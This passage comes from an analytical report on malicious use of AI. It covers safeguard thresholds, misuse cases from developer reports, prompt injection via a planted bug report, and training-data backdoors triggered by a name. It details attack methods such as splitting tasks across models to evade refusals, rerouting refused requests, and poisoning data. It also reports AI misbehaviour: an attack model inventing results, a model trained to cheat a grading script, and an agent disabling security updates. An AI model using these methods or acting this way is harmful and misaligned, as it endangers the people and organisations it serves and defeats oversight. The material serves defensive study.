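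The two companies differ most on cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's policy has no threshold and OpenAI's has two. A model reaches "High" if it automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems with no human involved. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold is vague and that AI might "massively boost" human hackers before it automates their work. This seems right, since a threat model for malicious users is about what people can do with a model, and a threshold based on automation could miss a large increase in their abilities.

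Once a model crosses a misuse threshold, OpenAI wants evidence that malicious users can't get dangerous help from it. The evidence might show that the model refuses harmful requests even when users try to jailbreak it, that monitoring catches those who succeed before they do too much harm, or that only people OpenAI has reason to trust have access.

Developers usually combine these methods. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes a four-layer plan from 2024. Access controls adjust the safeguards to the type of customer. Classifiers, smaller models trained to recognise dangerous material, check requests and answers in real time. Slower monitoring then examines conversations more closely, and a response team deals with new jailbreaks. Each layer has drawbacks. Strict classifiers, for example, block some legitimate biologists along with malicious users, so Anthropic exempts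 certain trusted customers.

How strong the layers must be depends on the actor. Anthropic used to look for weaknesses partly by paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, but a state could devote a large team to finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company therefore set out to build an internal method that would find at least as many serious jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards as all the outsiders combined. It announced in October 2026 that it had succeeded. This makes the test more demanding, but doesn't show that the safeguards would withstand a state.

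OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra shows how a threshold works in practice. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent. Eleven days later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework.

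OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed on 3 September that the model was Critical and announced its release as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the most powerful cybersecurity abilities would remain limited to a small group of trusted testers. The threshold thus affected how OpenAI developed and released the model, but delayed the release by weeks at most.

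### Combinations of safe models

Thresholds usually apply to one model at a time, but a malicious user can use several. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They observe that many harmful tasks consist of a difficult but harmless part and an easy but malicious part. A user can therefore give the difficult part to a leading model, which would refuse the malicious part, and give the malicious part to a weaker model that couldn't do the difficult one.

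In one formal threat model, the adversary has a set of models M. At each turn she looks at the models' outputs so far, chooses a model m and a prompt x, and receives the output o = m(x). A function r defines her goal, with r(o) = 1 if the output is what she wants and 0 if it isn't. She wins if she gets such an output within N turns. Developers normally test the case where M contains only one model. The adversary must also be unable to produce the output herself, or the models would give her no uplift.

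One of their experiments involved programs with a deliberate security flaw. An attacker might contribute such a program to a public software project to exploit the flaw later. The experiment used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, making 300 cases. The leading model wrote an ordinary program from a prompt that didn't mention a flaw, and the weaker model then altered it.

Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, never produced a flawed program on its own. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model from Meta, did so in 2% of cases. Together the two succeeded in 43%. Dividing the task was not enough without the stronger model, since Llama 2 70B succeeded in only 3% of cases when it did both parts separately. Other pairs gained less. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, went from 25% alone to 31% with Opus.

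Jones and colleagues used one language model to write the problems and another to judge the answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but errors by the judge seem unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 43%. In a further version, the weaker model generated its own harmless questions for the stronger one and then used the answers.

The stronger model in these experiments behaved as its developer intended, and nobody jailbroke it. Each request it received was harmless, so a monitor that checked requests one by one would have had little to flag. Even a perfectly aligned model can therefore add to the harm that people do with other models. The chance of success in the expected-harm calculation depends on everything available to the attacker, including models from other companies.

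The models in the study are long out of date, but the success rate generally rose with the quality of both the weaker and the stronger model. Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow and recommended that developers keep testing a model after its release, because any new model from another company might supply a missing part. OpenAI partly adopted this approach in 2025. It reviews its tests when people discover new ways to get more out of models, and it considers other companies' models when estimating the existing level of risk, but its thresholds still describe what a single model can do.

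### Models that anyone can download

The weaker model in such a combination need not be very weak. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer can't monitor these copies or close a malicious user's account. Before publication, it can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but Shah and colleagues note that users can easily undo this with further training.

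The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If that gap persists, account-level safeguards on a closed model keep a given hacking ability from becoming widely available for about half a year, after which a malicious user can get it from an open-weight model. The safeguards matter during those months, and afterwards they still matter for anyone who lacks the money or skill to run a large model themselves.

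This weakens a common argument for releasing models and then watching for trouble. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that when people can use a model only through the developer's service, small-scale misuse will probably come first, and the developer will notice it and can then withdraw the model. The argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw them after release. It also works less well for a harm like the hospital attack, where the first successful attempt may be catastrophic.

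Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. This holds for each system separately, but a malicious user can choose the system with the weakest safeguards.

In response, developers consider marginal risk, the risk that their own model adds to what already exists. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic has gone further. It originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Its current policy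 separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace.

That argument has some force, since one company's restraint achieves little if people can download an equivalent model. But every developer can make the same argument about its competitors, so safeguards could weaken step by step even if no single release adds much risk. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the competitor slows this process but does not prevent it.

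In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. This reasoning closely fits the procedure for malicious users. Many people would like to break into computers but can't turn a software flaw into a working attack, and a model could do this for them. While a developer has a temporary lead, it can restrict access to keep the model from most of these people as defenders make repairs.

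In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Amodei lists the delay among the decisions that show the company's commitment to safety, and thezvi agrees that it came at substantial cost. Amodei concedes that a critic could suggest other motives.

Outside evidence partly supported Anthropic's assessment. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear that Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws. The ability to exploit flaws may matter more for the threat model, because attackers can also use publicly known flaws that many organisations have not yet fixed.

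Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had about two months before general access. Their lead over people who need a model without safeguards would be longer. Based on Epoch AI's estimated gap, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive in October or November 2026, or later if its unusual jump in capability proved hard to match.

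## What have malicious users done with generative AI so far?

By late 2026 there is plenty of evidence on observed use, the last stage of Goldstein and Sastry's framework. It comes from AI companies' reports on users they have banned, and from researchers and officials. One way to judge this evidence is to compare it with a forecast experts made nearly five years before ChatGPT's release.

### The forecast of 2018

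In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) expected AI to change attacks in three ways. Existing kinds of attack would become cheaper, so more people could carry them out, more often and against more targets. Some new kinds would become possible. Attacks would also tend to become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace. Dario Amodei was one of the 26 authors, and his company, Anthropic, now publishes much of the evidence on whether these predictions were right.

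"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) predicted that, in digital security, AI would ease a choice that attackers had always faced. A fraudster could send one crude email to a million strangers, or spend days researching one person in order to deceive her. Software that did the research would let him deceive many people individually. In physical security, the report warned of attacks with drones, including swarms of thousands. In political security, it predicted more surveillance, targeted propaganda and manipulated video, and raised the most concern about authoritarian states.

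Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, that is, by early 2023. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the work, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, referred instead to the coming decade. The choice of period affects how accurate the forecast looks, because most of the cases below date from 2025 and 2026.

The forecast also covered only people and organisations that use AI, or compromise someone else's AI system, to undermine somebody's security. It excluded unintended harm, indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise among actors without malice, for example when developers neglect safety to get ahead of one another. It therefore did not cover AI systems that attack someone on their own initiative.

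In June 2026, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where several of the 2018 authors had worked, published a report on malicious use. According to Anadolu Agency, it calls cybercrime perhaps the most immediate risk and misinformation another major concern. It says current models are still limited in biology and chemistry. It also warns that people may have fewer chances to intervene when agents are misused or behave unexpectedly. The 2018 forecast had set aside unexpected behaviour.

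### Seven kinds of misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is probably the most detailed public record of misuse. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and sorts them into seven areas.

| Area | One case, according to Anthropic | Domain in the 2018 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Criminals breached one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers | Digital |
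| Influence operations | A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news websites | Political |
| Surveillance | One subscriber built a phone-monitoring system for Mali's intelligence service | Political |
| Scams and fraud | A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people | Digital |
| Biological misuse | A reseller gave virologists covert access to Claude | None |
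| Conventional weapons | A group in Yemen developed guidance software for a rocket | Physical |
| Distillation | Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into its own models | None |

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It differs from the other areas because the immediate victim is Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping it. Anthropic argues that distillation is also a safety problem, because the copy may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

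The surveillance cases fit the forecast best. The Malian system was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The subscriber had the warrant requirement removed from the part that compiles a file on any phone number. The system runs on local models, so banning the subscriber stopped further work on it but did not shut it down.

The forecast about propaganda was only half right. AI made propaganda much cheaper to produce, but propagandists still had to find an audience. The network of fake news sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic found little sign that real people engaged with them. The operations that reached large audiences did so mainly through state media such as radio and television. But Anthropic often catches such operations while they are being prepared, so its cases probably overrepresent failures.

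The results were more modest in physical security. The Yemeni group test-fired a guided rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. Freelancers in Russia wrote software for a swarm of armed drones and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but tested the swarm only in simulation.

The actors include suspected state groups, criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. Anthropic assesses uplift, the difference AI makes to the harm they do, by looking at speed, scale and depth. Attacks by criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, illustrate all three. In one attack, the criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The theft from the software provider's 200 customers shows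 the scale. Depth seems to mean how far an attacker gets into each victim's systems, and here the criminals often relied on Claude to find the valuable data in systems they didn't understand.

These figures describe what the criminals did with Claude, and nobody knows how well they would have done without it. Anthropic relies on its investigators' judgement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This judgement is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment with a comparison group.

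### Four operations

The first of these operations was state espionage, or something very close to it. Anthropic links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. The actor wanted military and diplomatic information, above all about Ukraine and the drones used there, and targeted more than 20 organisations. It used Claude at every stage, from choosing whom to deceive to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

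The most important change was that the group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malicious software, and rewrite the software until the products no longer did. Previously, spies had to start again once defenders learned to recognise their software. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can respond. Anthropic disrupted the group's use of Claude, but by then the group had taken email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African authority.

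The second operation is harder to classify by the usual types of actor. Its members were Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking at another. Yet Anthropic calls their work espionage, and it included collecting public documents that match the interests of Chinese intelligence.

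The undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations but compromised far fewer. Anthropic describes successful intrusions at an education company and a retailer, and the theft of citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. A lead agent divided the work among many others and used saved files to resume where it had stopped. Thirteen agents collected documents on a schedule. Others looked for unknown flaws in network equipment and reported more than a dozen possible ones in one month. This work is close to what OpenAI's High threshold describes, so the undergraduates may have been using abilities that OpenAI thinks need stronger safeguards. Anthropic banned their accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity.

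The third case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research was meant to make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity better. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute.

Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is not available. The platform sent their requests through computers in the United States and used a service that kept no record of the content. The platform's developer knew that the scientists disliked refusals, so he had it send a competitor's more permissive model any requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this rerouting because the developer presented it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

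Anthropic banned the accounts and, with partners, took down the relays. The operator returned within days. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and similar work could contribute to vaccines. Anthropic later saw Claude help edit the results of the chikungunya research, which suggests the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

A single French speaker with a political motive ran the last operation. In spring 2026 he attacked political parties, media and think tanks in Europe, and broke into at least 14 of his 42 targets. He used Claude without paying, through API keys that other people had accidentally left exposed. These keys are codes that identify a customer's software to Claude. He spread his requests across the stolen keys so that they blended in with the owners' requests.

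He also combined the stolen data with earlier leaks, including health identifiers, to build a search engine that let anyone look up supporters of a political movement by name. This could severely harm the people listed, but the harm would not meet a threshold defined in deaths or billions of dollars. The campaign ran for a month before Anthropic disrupted it.

### Which assumptions failed?

In these cases, an account often did not belong to a single user, although a developer who monitors accounts and closes those of malicious users assumes that it does. The virologists' platform gave many users shared access, and the French hacktivist had no account of his own. According to Anthropic, Alibaba sent up to nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

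Some users did not know they were using Claude. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought he was asking Moonshot's model to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. A threat model that starts from "a person with access to the model" has to allow for a chain of intermediaries, each of whom may have different aims.

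Developers used to assume that a human took part at each step of misuse. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), in misuse documented until 2025, language models mostly assisted people, for example by improving fraudulent emails or helping to write malicious software. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, a model carried out much of the attack, but it exaggerated its findings and invented results, so people had to check its work.

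By 2026, malicious users were leaving many more steps to AI. AI agents did nearly all the work when one of the criminals linked to ShinyHunters collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. However, people still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and decided how to make money from it. Anthropic adds that a human directed every step in several of the most serious breaches. This supports the objection to OpenAI's High threshold that AI can greatly increase the harm people do before it automates their work.

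The least reliable assumption was that a request reveals the user's intent. Claude's instructions on the dating apps looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and nothing in the conversations showed that the studio was charging people who thought they were talking to humans. In two weeks, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people. In another case, an Iranian developing surveillance tools made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. He had more success when he broke the work into small, innocent-looking tasks, a method Jones and colleagues had used with two models, though he needed only one.

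Even a complete view of the virologists' conversations would not have shown what their research was for, because scientists may not know this themselves. Thousands worked in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme believing it was basic or defensive science. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably recognise intent in such work, and that companies can safely offer advanced biological abilities only to users they have verified.

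Verification would help against the anonymous reseller but less against theft, since a key stolen from a verified customer would be worth more than an ordinary one. One Russian speaker has already tried to reach an unreleased Claude model, attacking about thirty AI companies in four days. He failed, but he had stolen working keys from an AI vendor in an earlier attack.

Other parts of the threat model were more accurate. None of the cyber operations relied on an entirely new technique, which fits the 2018 prediction that AI would mainly expand existing threats. Safeguards on the strongest models also limited misuse. A researcher planning risky bird flu experiments could use only weak Claude models for this work, and Anthropic estimates that he got little more than clerical help. Zhipu, another Chinese company, stopped trying to extract hacking abilities from the well-protected Claude Fable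 and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, because its staff judged that these had weaker safeguards.

The evidence on whether attackers still need skill is more ambiguous. Anthropic says that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its earlier *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who used AI to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it. But the students in Changsha had relevant training, and the hacktivist knew how to organise a team of agents. These cases are stronger evidence that AI lets fewer people do the work than that it lets unskilled people do it.

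Of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, 67.3% used AI to write malicious software or similar tools, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Anthropic found that high-risk actors now differ from the rest in "orchestration", the ability to get AI systems to carry out an operation together, rather than in technical skill. If so, a threat model that ranks actors only by technical skill will misjudge some of them.

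### How much can developers see?

Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones, so they show what is possible but not how common it is. The sample of 832 accounts is broader, but it includes only users whom Anthropic caught. If careful users are harder to catch, the sample makes malicious users look clumsier than they are.

The closest thing to a count of all activity, harmful or not, comes from biology. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some could also have served harmful ends. The five biological cases in the report, read alone, could easily have led a reader to expect something worse.

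Developers also see only the part of an operation that passes through their own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that malicious users typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models at different stages. The dating apps, for example, used Claude to hold the conversations and another company's model to suggest replies for the real people the studio had hired. Each company could have seen what looked like a fairly harmless service. In principle, companies can share what they find, and Anthropic says it shared its findings with the others. It also notes that Google published a tracker of distillation attacks earlier in the year.

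A more difficult problem is that the developer decides what to publish about its own product. Anthropic has reasons to present itself as vigilant and its newest safeguards as effective, and some of the companies it accuses of distillation compete with it. It does publish embarrassing details, such as Claude's work on the virologists' platform and requests for surveillance software that its safeguards failed to block. Most of the cases rest on Anthropic's word, but some have outside support. Microsoft independently described how the Russian group attacked hotel guests, and a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

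The 2018 forecast that AI would make attacks harder to trace is only partly right. Stolen keys make the wrong person look responsible, and a skilful attack is no longer evidence that a state was behind it. But when an attacker uses a company's model to plan an operation, the company has a record of it. Anthropic was able to describe one hacker's job interviews because it had such a record. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no such record, so developers' reports will not include him.

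*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) recommends that regulators require developers to report the uplift their models may provide, and that security teams and developers build a shared database linking misuse of AI to actual cyberattacks. The database seems more useful, because security teams, who see the damage, could use it to check the accounts of developers, who see the prompts.

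### Terrorism and the Belfer Center's predictions

Evidence on terrorism comes mostly from outside AI companies. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in Nigeria. They said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to handle captured weapons, make its bombs deadlier and learn from failed attacks. The article also reports a test, published on 18 November 2026, in which the US government's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks.

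The auditors' test, like the MIT students' exercise, shows that misuse is plausible but doesn't measure uplift. The interviews are more worrying because they concern real use by a group that was already killing people. However, they rely on the recollections of former members, who may overrate how much the technology helped them. Homeland Security Newswire acknowledges that none of these cases has reached the level of the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts warn about.

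Sceptics think such an attack is less likely than the warnings suggest. Homeland Security Newswire's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* finds limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' abilities, and argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. That preference is a good reason not to expect elaborate new weapons from them, but it does little to rule out their use of chatbots, which are cheap and accessible and which former Boko Haram members evidently found reliable enough.

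*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major terrorist attack that uses AI for cyber, biological or chemical means. Co-author Stephen Casper explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

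Casper predicts that the attacker will probably use an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He reasons that developers of closed models have well-developed defences, and that a model with all of them is very secure, though not perfectly, against consistent misuse. The virologists' platform fits this reasoning, since it sent the requests that Claude refused to a more permissive model.

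To test the prediction fairly, someone would have to define "poor safeguards" before the attack. Otherwise almost any closed model a terrorist used would look poorly protected afterwards, and the prediction could hardly fail. Investigators would also need to find out which model the attacker used. They could ask the developer of a closed model for its records, but with an open-weight model they might have to recover the attacker's computer.

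The definition also leaves out the kind of terrorism for which there is most evidence. If Boko Haram used a chatbot's advice to build a bomb that killed 60 people, the attack would not be cyber, biological or chemical, so the nine predictions would remain untested.

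## What if the attacker is neither the user nor the model?

The malicious users described so far all got a model to work for them, some of them through other people's accounts. A malicious third party can cause harm even when the user is honest and the model has no goals that conflict with the user's. The attacker can plant text where the model will read it, contaminate its training data, or take over the tools and credentials connected to it.

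### How an injection crosses a trust boundary

Suppose the accounting company's agent is still fixing the rounding of invoice totals. A stranger files a bug report, describing a real rounding error and, further down, asking whoever handles the report to attach a settings file from the test machine. That file contains credentials. The report crosses the first trust boundary when the model reads it alongside the engineer's request. If the model follows the stranger's request, its output becomes a command at the second boundary, and a tool fetches the file with the agent's permissions. The agent then posts the file in a public reply, and the credentials cross the boundary between the company's network and the internet.

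Each step looks acceptable on its own. Anyone may file a bug report, and the agent may read the settings file and reply to customers. The stranger had no permission to see the file, but the agent did. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a trusted component that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. David C argues that engineers can fix this fault in an ordinary program, but that language models are "inherently confusable".

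A jailbreak has to overcome the model's training to refuse, but the stranger may not have to, because attaching a file to a message is an ordinary task that the model should perform when the engineer asks. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore gives the company little protection against this attack. The injection also has different victims, the engineer and her employer, and she would stop the agent if she noticed.

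The attacker therefore has to hide what he is doing. He can use invisible fonts, for example, as Rescorla (2026) notes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. Rescorla reports that in 2025 a researcher named Lin found 18 papers on a preprint site with hidden instructions, such as an order to write only a positive review. It is unclear whether the instructions worked.

The attacker's need for secrecy gives defenders one advantage. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. But an attacker who can obtain the same agent software could practise on a separate copy first.

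### Why instructions and data are hard to separate

Programmers protect a database from commands typed into a web form by first sending it the real command, with a gap for the visitor's entry. The database then treats whatever fills the gap as a value.

A language model has no strict separation between instructions and data, and putting markers around outside text only makes the model less likely to obey instructions in it. Filters that block suspicious phrases don't solve the problem either, because an attacker can always find another wording.

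Even with better markers, the agent would have to judge which instructions in a bug report serve the engineer's purpose. An honest report contains instructions she wants the agent to follow, such as which amounts to enter and which totals to compare, and a clever attacker will write instructions that look equally useful to her.

David C thinks that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, and Rescorla thinks complete prevention may be infeasible with current types of model. David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker can do as much through an injection as they could with direct access to the agent's tools. He likes a rule that two software developers worked out in an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

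Applied strictly, this rule would stop the company's agent from editing any code after it had read a stranger's report, which would defeat the agent's purpose. The company could instead have one agent read the report and fill in a form with fixed fields for the amount, the currency and the expected total. A second agent, which may edit the code, would see only the form. An attacker can hardly hide an instruction in a number, but the second agent would miss any useful detail that had no field.

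Restricting permissions does not protect the quality of the agent's work. As Rescorla points out, restrictions can stop an agent from sending files to a stranger but not from giving a bad paper a good review. An injection that gets the agent to write code that rounds totals in one customer's favour also needs only the permissions the agent already has. The company would have to catch the error when it reviews the code.

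Attackers can also exploit an agent's surroundings without giving it instructions. Willison (2026) described a case in which an automated safety check let a coding agent start a malicious program and then blocked the agent's command to stop it. A reader objected that the agent had never followed instructions from the malicious website involved, and Willison agreed that this was not a classic prompt injection. His advice to run unattended agents in a sandbox, restrict their internet access and keep credentials out of their reach applies to both kinds of attack.

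### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also act long before anyone uses the model. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where anyone can publish. Rescorla gives the example of Russia's "Pravda" network, which publishes disinformation in bulk so that AI developers will collect it. Other people poison data to protect their own work, altering images to make them less useful for training.

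A more targeted attack plants a backdoor that responds only to a chosen trigger. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of very different sizes, however much clean data the models also received. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor.

In their main experiment, the researchers told a small language model, the "teacher", to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. This produced 5,000 poisoned examples containing no German. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's traits from such seemingly unrelated data, but a "student", a second copy of the same model, never answered in German after training on these examples alone.

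The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists that the same model had written, without the instruction to use German, for users with other names or no name. After this change, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. The student still produced no German after the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone, so longer training was not the cause.

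Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation that resembles how people work out which food disagrees with them. Someone who gets a headache whenever she has red wine with cheese can't tell which is to blame. If she then drinks the wine without the cheese on several evenings and feels fine, she will suspect the cheese. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, and training tends to attach the trait to the task. Ordinary conversations don't contain the task, so the trait doesn't show. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name Michael as the explanation for the trait.

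They express this in a formula for L, the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when somebody mentions Michael in an ordinary conversation:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

The number of poisoned examples is n_p, and the number of clean ones is n_c. The value of q ranges from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, when they involve the same task. The constants a and c describe how strongly the student resists change. The student behaves as though it had already seen the task a times and the name c times, always without the trait. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task makes up far more of each example than the name does.

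With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated clean data leaves L at 3%. The 76% is close to the measured 72%, but this is weak support for the formula because the constants are only illustrative. The formula also doesn't explain why another small model learned the trait from 100,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

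In a further experiment with more harmful behaviour, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on simple tasks under standing instructions that its only goal was to pass the grading script. A student trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the same instructions, compared with 4.3% for an untrained model. Replacing four fifths of the poisoned examples with clean ones raised the rate to 15.7%. Under ordinary instructions the rate was 4.5%, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would not have noticed the problem.

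This matters for anyone who buys training data. Suppose the accounting company buys examples from a contractor and checks them by training a trial model on that batch alone. The trial model behaves normally, so the company mixes the batch with its own clean examples of the same task, which supply the contrast the backdoor needs. The attacker doesn't need access to the clean data. The company should test a model trained on the final mixture, although the test would reveal the backdoor only if it happened to include the trigger.

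Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify the source of data, such as a contractor's standard template, before mixing it with other data. They haven't tested this as a defence, but the German answers disappeared when they deleted the names from all the examples. Their language experiments used two small models and covered only fine-tuning, which is additional training after a model's main training. In the German experiment, the attack needed about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones to work. The finding is a good reason to change how companies check data, but it gives little evidence of how common such backdoors are.

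### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the claim, as The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reported. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) gives the sequence of events from Binance's own report:

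- In June, an engineer who was looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered program. Binance replaced his computer and credentials, but the attackers had learned his role and his colleagues' names.
- In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a malicious "assignment" onto his work computer.
- On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two more engineers' computers. One belonged to the engineer from June, and on it they found a token that let its holder deploy software.
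- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to deploy a malicious program, which reached the service that authorises payments.

The attackers used the AI tool to get from one employee's computer to two others, where they found the permission they needed. The tool itself did not move the money. According to HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*, which gives the loss in Australian dollars, Binance did not explain what the tool was or how the attackers used it. They may have used prompt injection, but they already controlled an employee's computer, so they may have given the tool orders in his name. If so, filtering outside text would not have helped, but limiting the tool to what that employee could do himself might have stopped them from reaching the other two computers.

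Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, calls the use of the victim's own AI a new aspect of the attack (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack* summarises his view that the other steps needed no language model and relied on an infected installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions.

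Only the use of the AI tool seems new, and even that has a precedent. Intruders have long used companies' remote-administration software to move from one computer to the next. An AI tool with similar reach gives them the same opportunity, and a company may not think to guard it as carefully.

### What governments tell organisations to assume

Six months before the theft, security agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand issued joint advice on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly", and to put containment and the ability to undo mistakes ahead of efficiency. They also say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

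In one scenario, an agent handles purchasing and has access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all of the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything.

The agencies' assumption doesn't depend on why an agent misbehaves. They also describe a case with no attacker, in which an agent tasked with keeping a system running switches off security updates because they require a restart. Confusingly, they use the heading "Rogue agents" for agents that attackers have compromised.

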